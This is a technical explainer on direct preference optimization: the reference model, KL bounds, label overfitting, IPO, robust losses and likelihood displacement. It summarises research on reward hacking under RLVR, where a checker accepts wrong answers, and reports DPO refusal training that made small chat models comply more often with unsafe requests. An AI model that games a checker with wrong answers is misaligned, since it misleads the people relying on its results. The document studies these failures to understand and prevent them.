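Both values of β are realistic, because Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. At β = 0.5, a pair has almost no influence once its margin reaches 10 nats. At β = 0.1, a pair with that margin still has about half its initial weight, even though the policy has already multiplied the odds by 22,000.

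The three-response example shows how the weight slows the growth of the margin. Suppose training repeats the single pair in which C beats B, with β = 1 and a step size of 1. The margin is about 3 nats after ten steps and about 5.3 after a hundred. With a constant weight of 1, it would be 20 nats after ten steps and 200 after a hundred.

Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted objective called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, which they attributed to unconstrained likelihood minimisation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an objective that rewards lowering one can always be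 improved by lowering it further.

This result is good evidence that a fading weight helps, but weaker evidence that the reference does, because unlikelihood lacks both and a loss could base its weight on the policy's own odds alone. The published evidence of degeneration on summaries also consists of only two sample responses, with no measured rate. The reference provides the starting point from which the weight measures progress.

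Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that this starting point stabilises training when the reference agrees with the label. When it doesn't, they argue, like Yang and colleagues, that the weight can fade before the policy ranks the pair correctly. Such pairs are common. Even a reference already trained on preferences favoured the rejected response in about 45% of the pairs they examined.

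The weight also never reaches zero, so if all the labels on a pair agree, the shrinking weight slows the policy's change but never stops it.

### How far can the optimum move?

The KL penalty also limits how far the best policy can be from the reference. The proof takes three lines. Because π* maximises the RLHF objective, it must score at least as well as the reference, whose own penalty is zero:

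E_π*[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r]

Write Δr for the gain in expected reward, E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r]. Rearranging gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δr / β

The gain in reward therefore limits how far the optimum can move from the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed 1, so at β = 0.1 the divergence can't exceed 10 nats. The table compares the bound with the true divergence for the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

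| β | Gain in expected reward | Bound on KL | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 13.0 | 1.61 |

The bound is loose at β = 0.1 because the optimum already gives C almost every time and can hardly shift any further. A real language model has a vast number of possible responses, so its policy can change much more.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use this bound to argue that preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while roughly preserving the knowledge itself. They have to assume that small changes in the model's answers imply small changes in its stored knowledge.

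Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply a similar bound to reward hacking. They study reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest, and they define a hack as a wrong response that the checker accepts. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of a hack can differ from the reference's by at most √(KL/2). Suppose the checker accepts 60% of the reference's responses. The reward can then rise by at most 0.4, which limits the KL divergence to 0.4/β nats. At β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.04 nats and the probability of a hack can rise by at most 14 percentage points. At β = 1, the limit is 45 points. At β = 0.1, the divergence may reach 4 nats, and the inequality no longer restricts hacking because its limit exceeds 100 points.

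Moya and colleagues stress that the bound limits the size of the change, not its direction. Hacks stay rare only if they were already rare in the reference model, and the penalty does not make them rarer.

Their version holds throughout training, but only for exact gradient ascent on the penalised objective, starting from the reference. Each step then raises the objective, so the policy always scores at least as well as the reference and the proof above still applies. DPO follows the gradient of a different loss, so the RLHF objective is not guaranteed to rise during training.

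The bound holds for the exact optimum, but not necessarily for other policies that training reaches. Suppose the dataset contains one mistaken label, which ranks B above C, and DPO trains on it for a hundred steps at β = 1. The probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.105, 0.892 and 0.003. Expected reward rises by 0.20, because B is better than A, but the KL divergence is 0.80, four times what the bound allows. Yamamoto and Kawahara give the same caveat, and attribute a late fall in accuracy in their runs to training past the optimum.

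### What freezing adds

Freezing the reference gives the implicit reward a fixed zero point. Throughout training, a response has an implicit reward of zero when the policy is exactly as likely to give it as the starting model was.

After one step on the pair in which C beats B, the margin is 1 and the weight has fallen to 0.27. If a developer now replaced the reference with the current policy, the margin would return to 0 and the weight to 0.5, although the policy hadn't changed. The same label would carry as much weight as it did the first time, and with repeated replacements the policy could drift any distance without the loss reflecting it. Some later methods update the reference on purpose, but they lose this fixed record of how far the policy has moved in total.

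Freezing the reference model also reduces the computing resources it needs. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen model needs only forward passes, the computation that turns text into probabilities. It needs no gradients or optimiser state, so developers can store it at lower numerical precision, move it to other hardware or run it as a separate service. They estimate that a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A DPO step runs one forward and one backward pass through the policy and one forward pass through the reference, so the reference accounts for about a quarter of the computation.

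DPO developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, because the loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published takes them as plain numbers and never calls the model. Each pair needs only two numbers, so 170,000 pairs take up less than 2 megabytes. Storing them saves computation only if training passes over the data more than once.

RLHF needs the reference model throughout training because its policy writes new responses at every step, and the reference has to score each of them to compute the penalty. A DPO run can discard the reference once it has scored the responses in the dataset, because the loss uses no others. The loss therefore places no direct limit on responses outside the dataset. It contains no KL term measured on the policy's own samples, so Rafailov and colleagues had to measure the KL divergence separately in an experiment on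 film reviews, by testing each policy on a set of prompts after every 100 training steps.

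## Does the reference stop DPO from overfitting its preference labels?

DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference on the pairs in the dataset, and β is supposed to set how far apart the two can move. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this control fails when all the labels on a pair agree. DPO's optimum then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the objection applies to nearly all of their pairs.

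### When one response always wins

Take two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference, and suppose that a share p of people prefer A. The Bradley–Terry reward gap that reproduces this share is log[p/(1 − p)]. The formula for the best policy divides the gap by β to get the shift in log-odds, so the optimal probability of A is

σ(log[p/(1 − p)] / β)

| Share preferring A | Reward gap | Optimum for A, β = 1 | Optimum for A, β = 10 |
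|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.72 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

When 80% of people prefer A, a large β keeps the policy close to the reference's even odds, as intended. This constraint weakens as p, the share of people who prefer A, approaches 1. At p = 1, the log-odds gap that DPO tries to fit is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by a β of ten.

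Azar and colleagues trace this overfitting to the use of log-odds in both RLHF and DPO. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods in effect maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.9975 increases the log-odds by about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. The gain in log-odds can therefore outweigh a large KL penalty even when almost nobody would notice the improvement.

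### One label per pair

Few preferences are unanimous, but a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and the dataset contains one person's choice, the observed share is either 1 or 0. With the true share, DPO's optimum for A is 0.80 at β = 1 and 0.53 at β = 10. With one label for A, the optimum is 1 at both values of β. One time in five the label favours B, and the optimal policy then never produces A.

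A true share of 0.8 is realistic, since it implies that two labellers agree 68% of the time, a little less than the 73% reported for InstructGPT. Collecting more labels per pair helps only slowly. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, five 33% of the time, and ten still 11% of the time.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to a whole dataset. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, every minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β above zero. In their view, β can slow the optimiser down but can't change the solution it approaches.

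### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. Let μ be whatever produced the responses in the dataset, and let q(y) be the chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from μ. The objective is

maximise E[q(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective with q as the reward, so the same formula gives the best policy, and the optimal margin between two responses is [q(y₁) − q(y₂)]/β. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the margin cannot exceed 1/β.

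Nobody knows q, so the method needs a loss that uses only labels. Write h for the policy's margin between y₁ and y₂. The obvious loss is the squared difference between h and its optimal value:

(h − [q(y₁) − q(y₂)]/β)²

Azar and colleagues replace q(y₁) − q(y₂) with the label, which is 1 if the labeller preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The two aren't equal for any particular pair. However, the average losses differ only by a constant if both responses come independently from μ. Each labelled pair then counts twice, once in each order, which gives

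½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant

The IPO loss on a pair is therefore (margin − 1/(2β))². It increases as the margin moves away from 1/(2β) in either direction, whereas the DPO loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

If A is always preferred to B, and μ and the reference are both uniform, then q(A) is 3/4 and q(B) is 1/4, because half of each response's opponents are copies of itself and count as ties. The optimal probability of A is σ(0.5/β), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. Under DPO, it is 1 at all three values of β.

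IPO also can't distinguish a share of 0.8 from a share of 1 with only one label. At β = 1, its optimum for A is 0.62 if the label favours A, whereas the true share of 0.8 would give 0.57. If the label favours B, the optimum for A is 0.38, so IPO still makes mistakes, but β limits their size.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target, 1/(2β), may be too small to correct a reference that ranks a pair wrongly. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so if the reference favours the rejected response by 8 nats, the optimal policy still favours it by 3. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), so the policy as a whole can still move far from the reference.

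### Three ordered actions

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on a problem with three actions, a, b and c, and no prompts. The dataset contained each pair once: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had one adjustable score per action, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, using batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each run with ten random seeds.

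DPO ended up choosing option a every time at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large. IPO's formula gives optimal probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for options a, b and c at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

The same dataset shows a peculiarity of IPO that Fisch and colleagues describe. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, IPO's optimum separates a from c by 1/β nats. Adding the label that a beats c reduces this gap to 2/(3β), when it ought to increase it. This happens because the loss pulls every pair towards the same target gap, however far apart the responses are in the ranking.

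The experiment confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about language models. Each of the three labels was used in training about 54,000 times, and there were no other prompts to contradict them. The optimiser probably mattered too. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so DPO's fading gradient weight slows it much less than it slows plain gradient descent.

### Why RLHF might resist better

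RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss as DPO, so unanimous labels should also push its scores apart without limit. Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice because developers regularise reward models, which leaves them underfitted. Suppose training stops when the reward gap between A and B is 2, although the only label favours A. The best policy then gives A a probability of 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 10, so raising the KL penalty again keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

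The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues didn't train a reward model to check it. It also depends more on how people usually train the models than on any difference between the methods. If DPO training stopped when β times the margin reached 2, the policy's odds between A and B would be the same as in RLHF. Reward models can also overfit quickly, as InstructGPT's did in a single pass over its data.

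In one small experiment, however, a separate reward model gave no protection against wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They used 10,000 preference pairs and flipped 40% of the labels at random. With clean labels, both DPO and RLHF with PPO reached an average reward of 0.99. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and PPO 0.78. The noise was far heavier than in most real datasets.

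### Training stops before the limit

The margin would become infinite only if training never stopped. Over a realistic number of steps, a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference, because the gradient weight fades faster as the margin grows. In the two-response example, reducing the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6 nats. The weight at that margin is 0.39 at β = 0.1 but about 10^−20 at β = 10, which is too small for plain gradient descent to get that far in practice.

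Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, turned this into a formula. He assumes that a pair stops affecting the policy once the slope of its loss, β · σ(−β × margin), falls below some tolerance c. The tolerance stands for everything that ends training in practice, such as random noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving for the margin gives

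margin at stopping = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1)

This is finite for every β above 2c. Below 2c, the slope is too small for training to start. The margin is largest at a β of about 4.6c and shrinks as β grows further.

Kruzhilov found this shape when he trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by plain gradient descent. The policy hardly moved at β = 0.0005, while its KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. He estimated c at about 0.0006, which puts the peak near β = 0.003. The common setting of 0.1 would be well above that, where a larger β means a smaller move. But the tolerance depends on the training set-up, and adaptive optimisers partly hide the effect.

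This weakens the claim that DPO ignores its reference, but it also means β alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs had almost identical losses on held-out pairs, yet one policy had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

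That complicates early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as a standard remedy for overfitting. A developer who watches only the held-out DPO loss can't tell which of two runs has moved further. There may also be no stopping point that suits the whole dataset. Fisch and colleagues studied a simplified policy that only counts words and found that pairs with similar responses degrade sooner. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves the policy underfitted on pairs whose responses are clearly different.

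### How labels on other pairs help

The other gap between the argument and practice is that a network shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose 100 prompts each have a polite and a rude response, with one label per prompt, and 80 of the labels favour the polite one. A policy with separate parameters for every response would drive all 100 margins towards infinity, 20 of them in favour of the rude response. Suppose instead that the policy has a single adjustable number, which shifts the log-odds towards the polite response by the same amount on every prompt. Its optimal margin is (log 4)/β, the same as if one pair had received all 100 labels.

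A language model falls somewhere between these extremes. Fisch and colleagues think it is closer to the first, since it has billions of parameters and only a few labels per pair. The model can learn the general preference and still have enough capacity to memorise the exceptions.

DPO's gradient weight may encourage overfitting to the preference labels. *ROPO* (2024) explains that the weight is largest when the policy disagrees with the label, and that a policy that has learned the general preference disagrees mostly with wrong labels. If the policy favours the polite response by an implicit reward margin of 3, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a mistaken one has a weight of 0.95. This imbalance holds the margin at the right value when there is a single shared parameter, but in a network with spare capacity it directs training towards the mistaken labels.

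Moderate label noise nevertheless seems to do limited damage. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that, on a planning dataset, DPO's win rate against the language model PaLM 2-L fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. The SFT model's win rate was 47.7%. In the film-review experiment, where 40% of the labels were wrong, DPO's average reward dropped to 0.72 after 400 steps before recovering to 0.88. The drop came before training had completed one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't have caused it.

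### Softening the labels

Label smoothing deals with the infinite optimum directly by treating each label as possibly wrong. If ε is the assumed chance of an error, the loss on a pair is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(β × margin) − ε · log σ(−β × margin)

The second term grows as the margin widens, so the loss has a minimum at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β. With ε = 0.1 this is 2.2/β, and the optimal probability of A in the two-response example is 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 10. IPO's target of 0.5/β corresponds to ε = 0.38, so for a single label IPO behaves like smoothing with an assumed label error rate of 38%.

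Label smoothing has a finite optimum, but it did worse than plain DPO in several tests. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 45.8% and label smoothing by 39.2%. In the planning experiment with 30% of labels flipped, label smoothing won 70.6% of comparisons and DPO won 79.6%. On the film reviews, both label smoothing and IPO scored slightly below DPO.

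Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, reverses the sign of the second term and divides the total by 1 − 2ε. If ε is the true error rate, the average loss over noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. Robust DPO gained 51.2% in the Llama 2 test and kept a reward of 0.99 on the film reviews, where the experimenters knew the error rate. In ordinary use, developers would have to tune ε.

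The improvements in these experiments came from better averaging over noisy labels, not from a finite target for each pair, which suggests that the infinite optimum is not DPO's main problem. Robust DPO has a worse optimum for a single label than DPO. Its gradient weight is the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never fades to zero, and the loss on one pair has no lower limit. It works because the extra gradient contributions from right and wrong labels cancel across many pairs. The method that did best in the planning experiment also keeps an infinite optimum. It multiplies the margin by a measure of the label's confidence, which only reduces the influence of doubtful pairs.

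### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues instead bring back the explicit reward model, without the reinforcement learning. They train a reward model r on the preference pairs and then fit the policy's implicit rewards to its scores, with the loss

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × margin)²

The optimal margin is the difference in scores divided by β, so it is finite whenever the scores are finite, as they are here. This gives DPO the protection that Azar and colleagues attributed to RLHF. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises the loss is the RLHF optimum for that reward model.

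They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a reward model trained on human labels as the source of truth. They relabelled the data with this model and selected sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of labels that favoured the longer summary from 20% to 80%. All methods improved on the SFT model. When the labels favoured the longer summary in half the pairs or fewer, distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases.

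This is good evidence that distillation helps with biased data, but a weaker test of overfitting to chance errors, because all the labels came from one consistent scorer. The experimenters also built the ensemble around a bias they already knew about. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

On a dialogue dataset without an added bias, the differences were small. DPO beat the SFT model in 64.2% of comparisons, distillation from one reward model in 65.6%, and the ensemble in 65.8%. In direct comparisons, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. If infinite optimal margins seriously harmed ordinary DPO training, replacing them with finite ones should have made a bigger difference.

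### What generalisation theory shows

Generalisation theory studies how well a policy trained on a limited set of labels will rank new pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues gave an early bound for DPO that covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalisation. In their bound, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. With their corrected loss, label errors at rate ε multiply the number of pairs needed to reach the same bound by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at 20% errors and 25 at 40%.

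Such bounds become less useful as preferences approach certainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the squared error in estimated reward differences by an expression that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The bound is about a hundred times larger if preferences can reach 99.99% instead of 99%, and it is infinite if they can reach 100%.

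*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies training that stops after a limited number of steps. Its model has two clusters of prompts, each with its own correct one-token answer, and some of the labels are flipped. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero until the share of flipped labels approaches one half. With a larger dataset, the share can get closer to one half before the error rises. As in the politeness example, correct labels on similar prompts outweigh the mistakes, but this setting is more realistic.

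Researchers tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about an AI's attitudes, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy held up longer for statements about acausal trade, which the model represented as two well-separated groups, than for statements about removing safety precautions, where the groups were closer together. DPO and IPO followed similar patterns, as the theory predicts. The theory covers both losses because whether a loss has a finite target doesn't matter in the early steps. The protection comes from stopping early, and the number of steps the theorem allows falls with the square of β.

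In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of error. The network may be too small to represent the right scores, the dataset may be too small to estimate them, or the preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A larger network reduces the first error and more data reduces the second, but neither removes the third. To measure the third, they add up the log-odds of preference around a triangle of responses. Under Bradley–Terry, the sum is zero. In the earlier cycle of P, Q and R, where each response beats the next by two votes to one, it is 3 log 2, or 2.08. If the dataset draws the three responses equally often, their bound on the unavoidable extra loss is 0.040, close to the true value of 0.038.

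Their guarantee for finite datasets applies to policies whose implicit rewards they clip to a fixed range, so it doesn't rely on the reference to prevent extreme margins. Standard DPO doesn't clip these rewards. The guarantee also excludes preferences that are truly certain. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) similarly assumes that all log-ratios are finite and that the loss reaches its minimum, which fails in the one-label example unless something else limits the policy.

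The guarantee is also loose at realistic dataset sizes. With 100,000 preference pairs, implicit rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, and 95% confidence, the term that depends directly on the number of pairs is 0.086. Under Wills and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy at ranking pairs, that term alone means the policy's accuracy could be 41 percentage points below the best possible.

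## What happens to responses that are not in the data?

The DPO loss scores only the two responses in each labelled pair, but a prompt has an enormous number of other possible responses. Their probabilities still change during training, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If the labelled responses become less likely, others must become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which.

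### A tie that the loss can't break

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two votes, one for A over B and one for B over A. These votes balance, so the DPO loss is lowest when the margin between A and B is zero. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely achieves this, regardless of how much probability it gives C.

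| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | DPO loss per vote | KL from reference | RLHF objective with all rewards zero, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (the reference) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0, 0, 1 (in the limit) | 0.69 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

The last row is a limit because a log-ratio is undefined when the policy's probability is exactly zero, but a policy of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 has the same loss. Changing β doesn't change the loss, since β only multiplies a margin of zero. The RLHF objective does differ across the three policies. If all the rewards are equal, only the KL penalty matters, so the best policy is the reference.

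RLHF can also have this problem, because the two votes contain no information about C's reward. A reward model could accidentally score C one point too high, and at β = 1 the best policy would then give C a probability of 0.58. The size of the reward model's error limits the damage. DPO has no separate estimate of C's reward to impose such a limit, so C's implicit reward can rise above A's and B's without changing the loss.

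Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, generalise the example by writing the loss as a logistic regression. Each labelled pair is a row in a table that has one column for every possible response to every prompt. The row has +1 under the preferred response, −1 under the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. There are vastly more columns than rows, so many policies fit the labels equally well. Their proposition gives two conditions under which infinitely many minima of the loss put weight on responses outside the data:

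- some change to the log-probabilities of labelled responses leaves every margin as it was
- every prompt has at least one response that the dataset doesn't contain

The proof starts from a policy that minimises the loss. Without changing the loss, it then lowers the probability of a labelled response and gives the freed probability to a response outside the data.

The condition on margins is easier to satisfy than Rafailov and colleagues suggest, because lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount never changes their margin. They offer conflicting votes as a case that satisfies the condition, but conflicting votes matter because they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With a single unopposed vote the loss has no minimum, but at any value of the loss, both log-probabilities can still be lowered equally without changing it.

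IPO has the same problem, despite its finite target. In the example, its loss is also lowest when A and B are equally likely, however likely C is. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that IPO no longer has a unique solution when the data don't cover every response that the reference model can produce.

The proposition shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of language generation in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences. Then, to make data deliberately and extremely scarce, they trained it on a single preference between two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the margin is wide enough. All three methods moved a substantial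 share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. DPO sometimes kept a lot of probability on the preferred sequence, but its results varied from run to run, as expected when the loss doesn't determine the outcome.

### Why the preferred response becomes less likely

In real DPO runs, the preferred response often becomes less likely. The loss allows this but doesn't require it. In the earlier example of a single training step, each response had its own adjustable score, and the preferred response's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.33. In a language model, responses share parameters, so making one response less likely can make others less likely too.

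Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fall is normal. Developers usually make the reference by running SFT on the preferred responses, so those responses should resemble samples from the reference. If they do, their average log-ratio is approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This average is minus the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so it falls below zero whenever the policy moves away from the reference. In the earlier two-response example, where training moved the policy from probabilities of 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.51, even though the policy may have moved in the right direction.

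They checked this on Reddit summaries with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. As the log-ratio of held-out preferred responses fell, win rates first rose and then declined. A moderate fall therefore accompanies improvement, and they even call it necessary. But their argument concerns only an average over responses that the reference model already favours, so it doesn't show that the responses gaining probability are good ones.

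### How training for "No" can produce "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model uses a single token to answer whether it agrees. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average fall during training.

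| Model | Token pair | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "Sure" |

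The size of the fall in the preferred token's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall in the table is harmless, because the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" did more damage, although the preferred token's probability fell less in Gemma-2B.

A language model computes each token's probability from a score. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, called the unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. DPO raises the preferred response's margin over the rejected one by moving the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of every other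 token whose unembedding points in that direction.

A simplified example shows how "Yes" can gain the most from training. Suppose the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" differ only along one axis, on which "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The direction from "Never" to "No" is positive, which is also the direction of "Yes". If training moves the hidden embedding 2 units in that direction, each token's score changes by twice its position on the axis.

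| Token | Position | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | +2 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| "No" | −1 | −2 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| "Never" | −1.5 | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1 nat, so the DPO loss has improved, yet the policy now usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which training adjusts the embeddings directly. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster when its unembedding is more aligned with the rejected token's. For longer responses, similarity between the hidden embeddings also matters. The proof covers DPO, IPO and related losses, and the reference model affects only the shape of the loss. As with the gradient of a single pair, it changes the size of each update but not its direction, so it can't steer the probability away from "Yes".

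The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score turns the theory into a measurement. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the inner product of the preferred response's sum with itself. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, with each group having a different level of CHES score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the low-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

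*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also examines the effects of shared parameters. One training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. It barely changed the probability of an unrelated response, but it raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. The paper calls this last effect semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement.

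### When refusals turn into compliance

Single-token answers are not typical of ordinary use, so Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request. An automatic judge ranked refusals above answers, and a reward model broke ties. The models were already fairly cautious, and for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals.

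Training on these pairs made both models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Training with IPO caused the same problem.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the fall in refusal rates. Keeping 15% worked as well, but keeping more than that made the rates drop again. Pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to score low, while pairs of two refusals scored high.

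This is strong evidence that displacement can do real harm, but it comes from two small models and a deliberately narrow task. It doesn't imply that ordinary DPO runs usually cause such harm. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and infer that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, the squeezing effect, which starts from the downward push on the rejected response. Suppose the next token has four options, each with its own score, and their probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose also that a training step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last option.

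| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| S (pushed down) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

S's probability was already close to zero, yet P's rose by 0.10, mostly taken from Q and R. This is because lowering log π(S) raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so P's score rises by 0.7 and R's by only 0.09. If the preferred response depends on tokens such as Q and R, it becomes less likely even though nothing lowered its probability directly.

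If a DPO step involved only a single choice between two tokens, the upward push on the preferred token would cancel these side effects. Real responses diverge after a few tokens, so the upward and downward pushes act on different contexts and don't cancel exactly. The squeeze is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when the responses come from people or from another model.

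To test the account, they trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many responses to 500 of the prompts, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected responses, and random sentences. Every type of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. The probability moved to the model's most likely next tokens. Their log-probabilities, summed over all positions in the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was a larger gain than that of the preferred response during SFT, which rose from −130 to −90.

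A model's most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and a policy that concentrates on them may repeat itself. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as an explanation for repetitive output after preference training. Eight passes over the data is far more than the single pass many developers use, so a typical run should show a milder effect.

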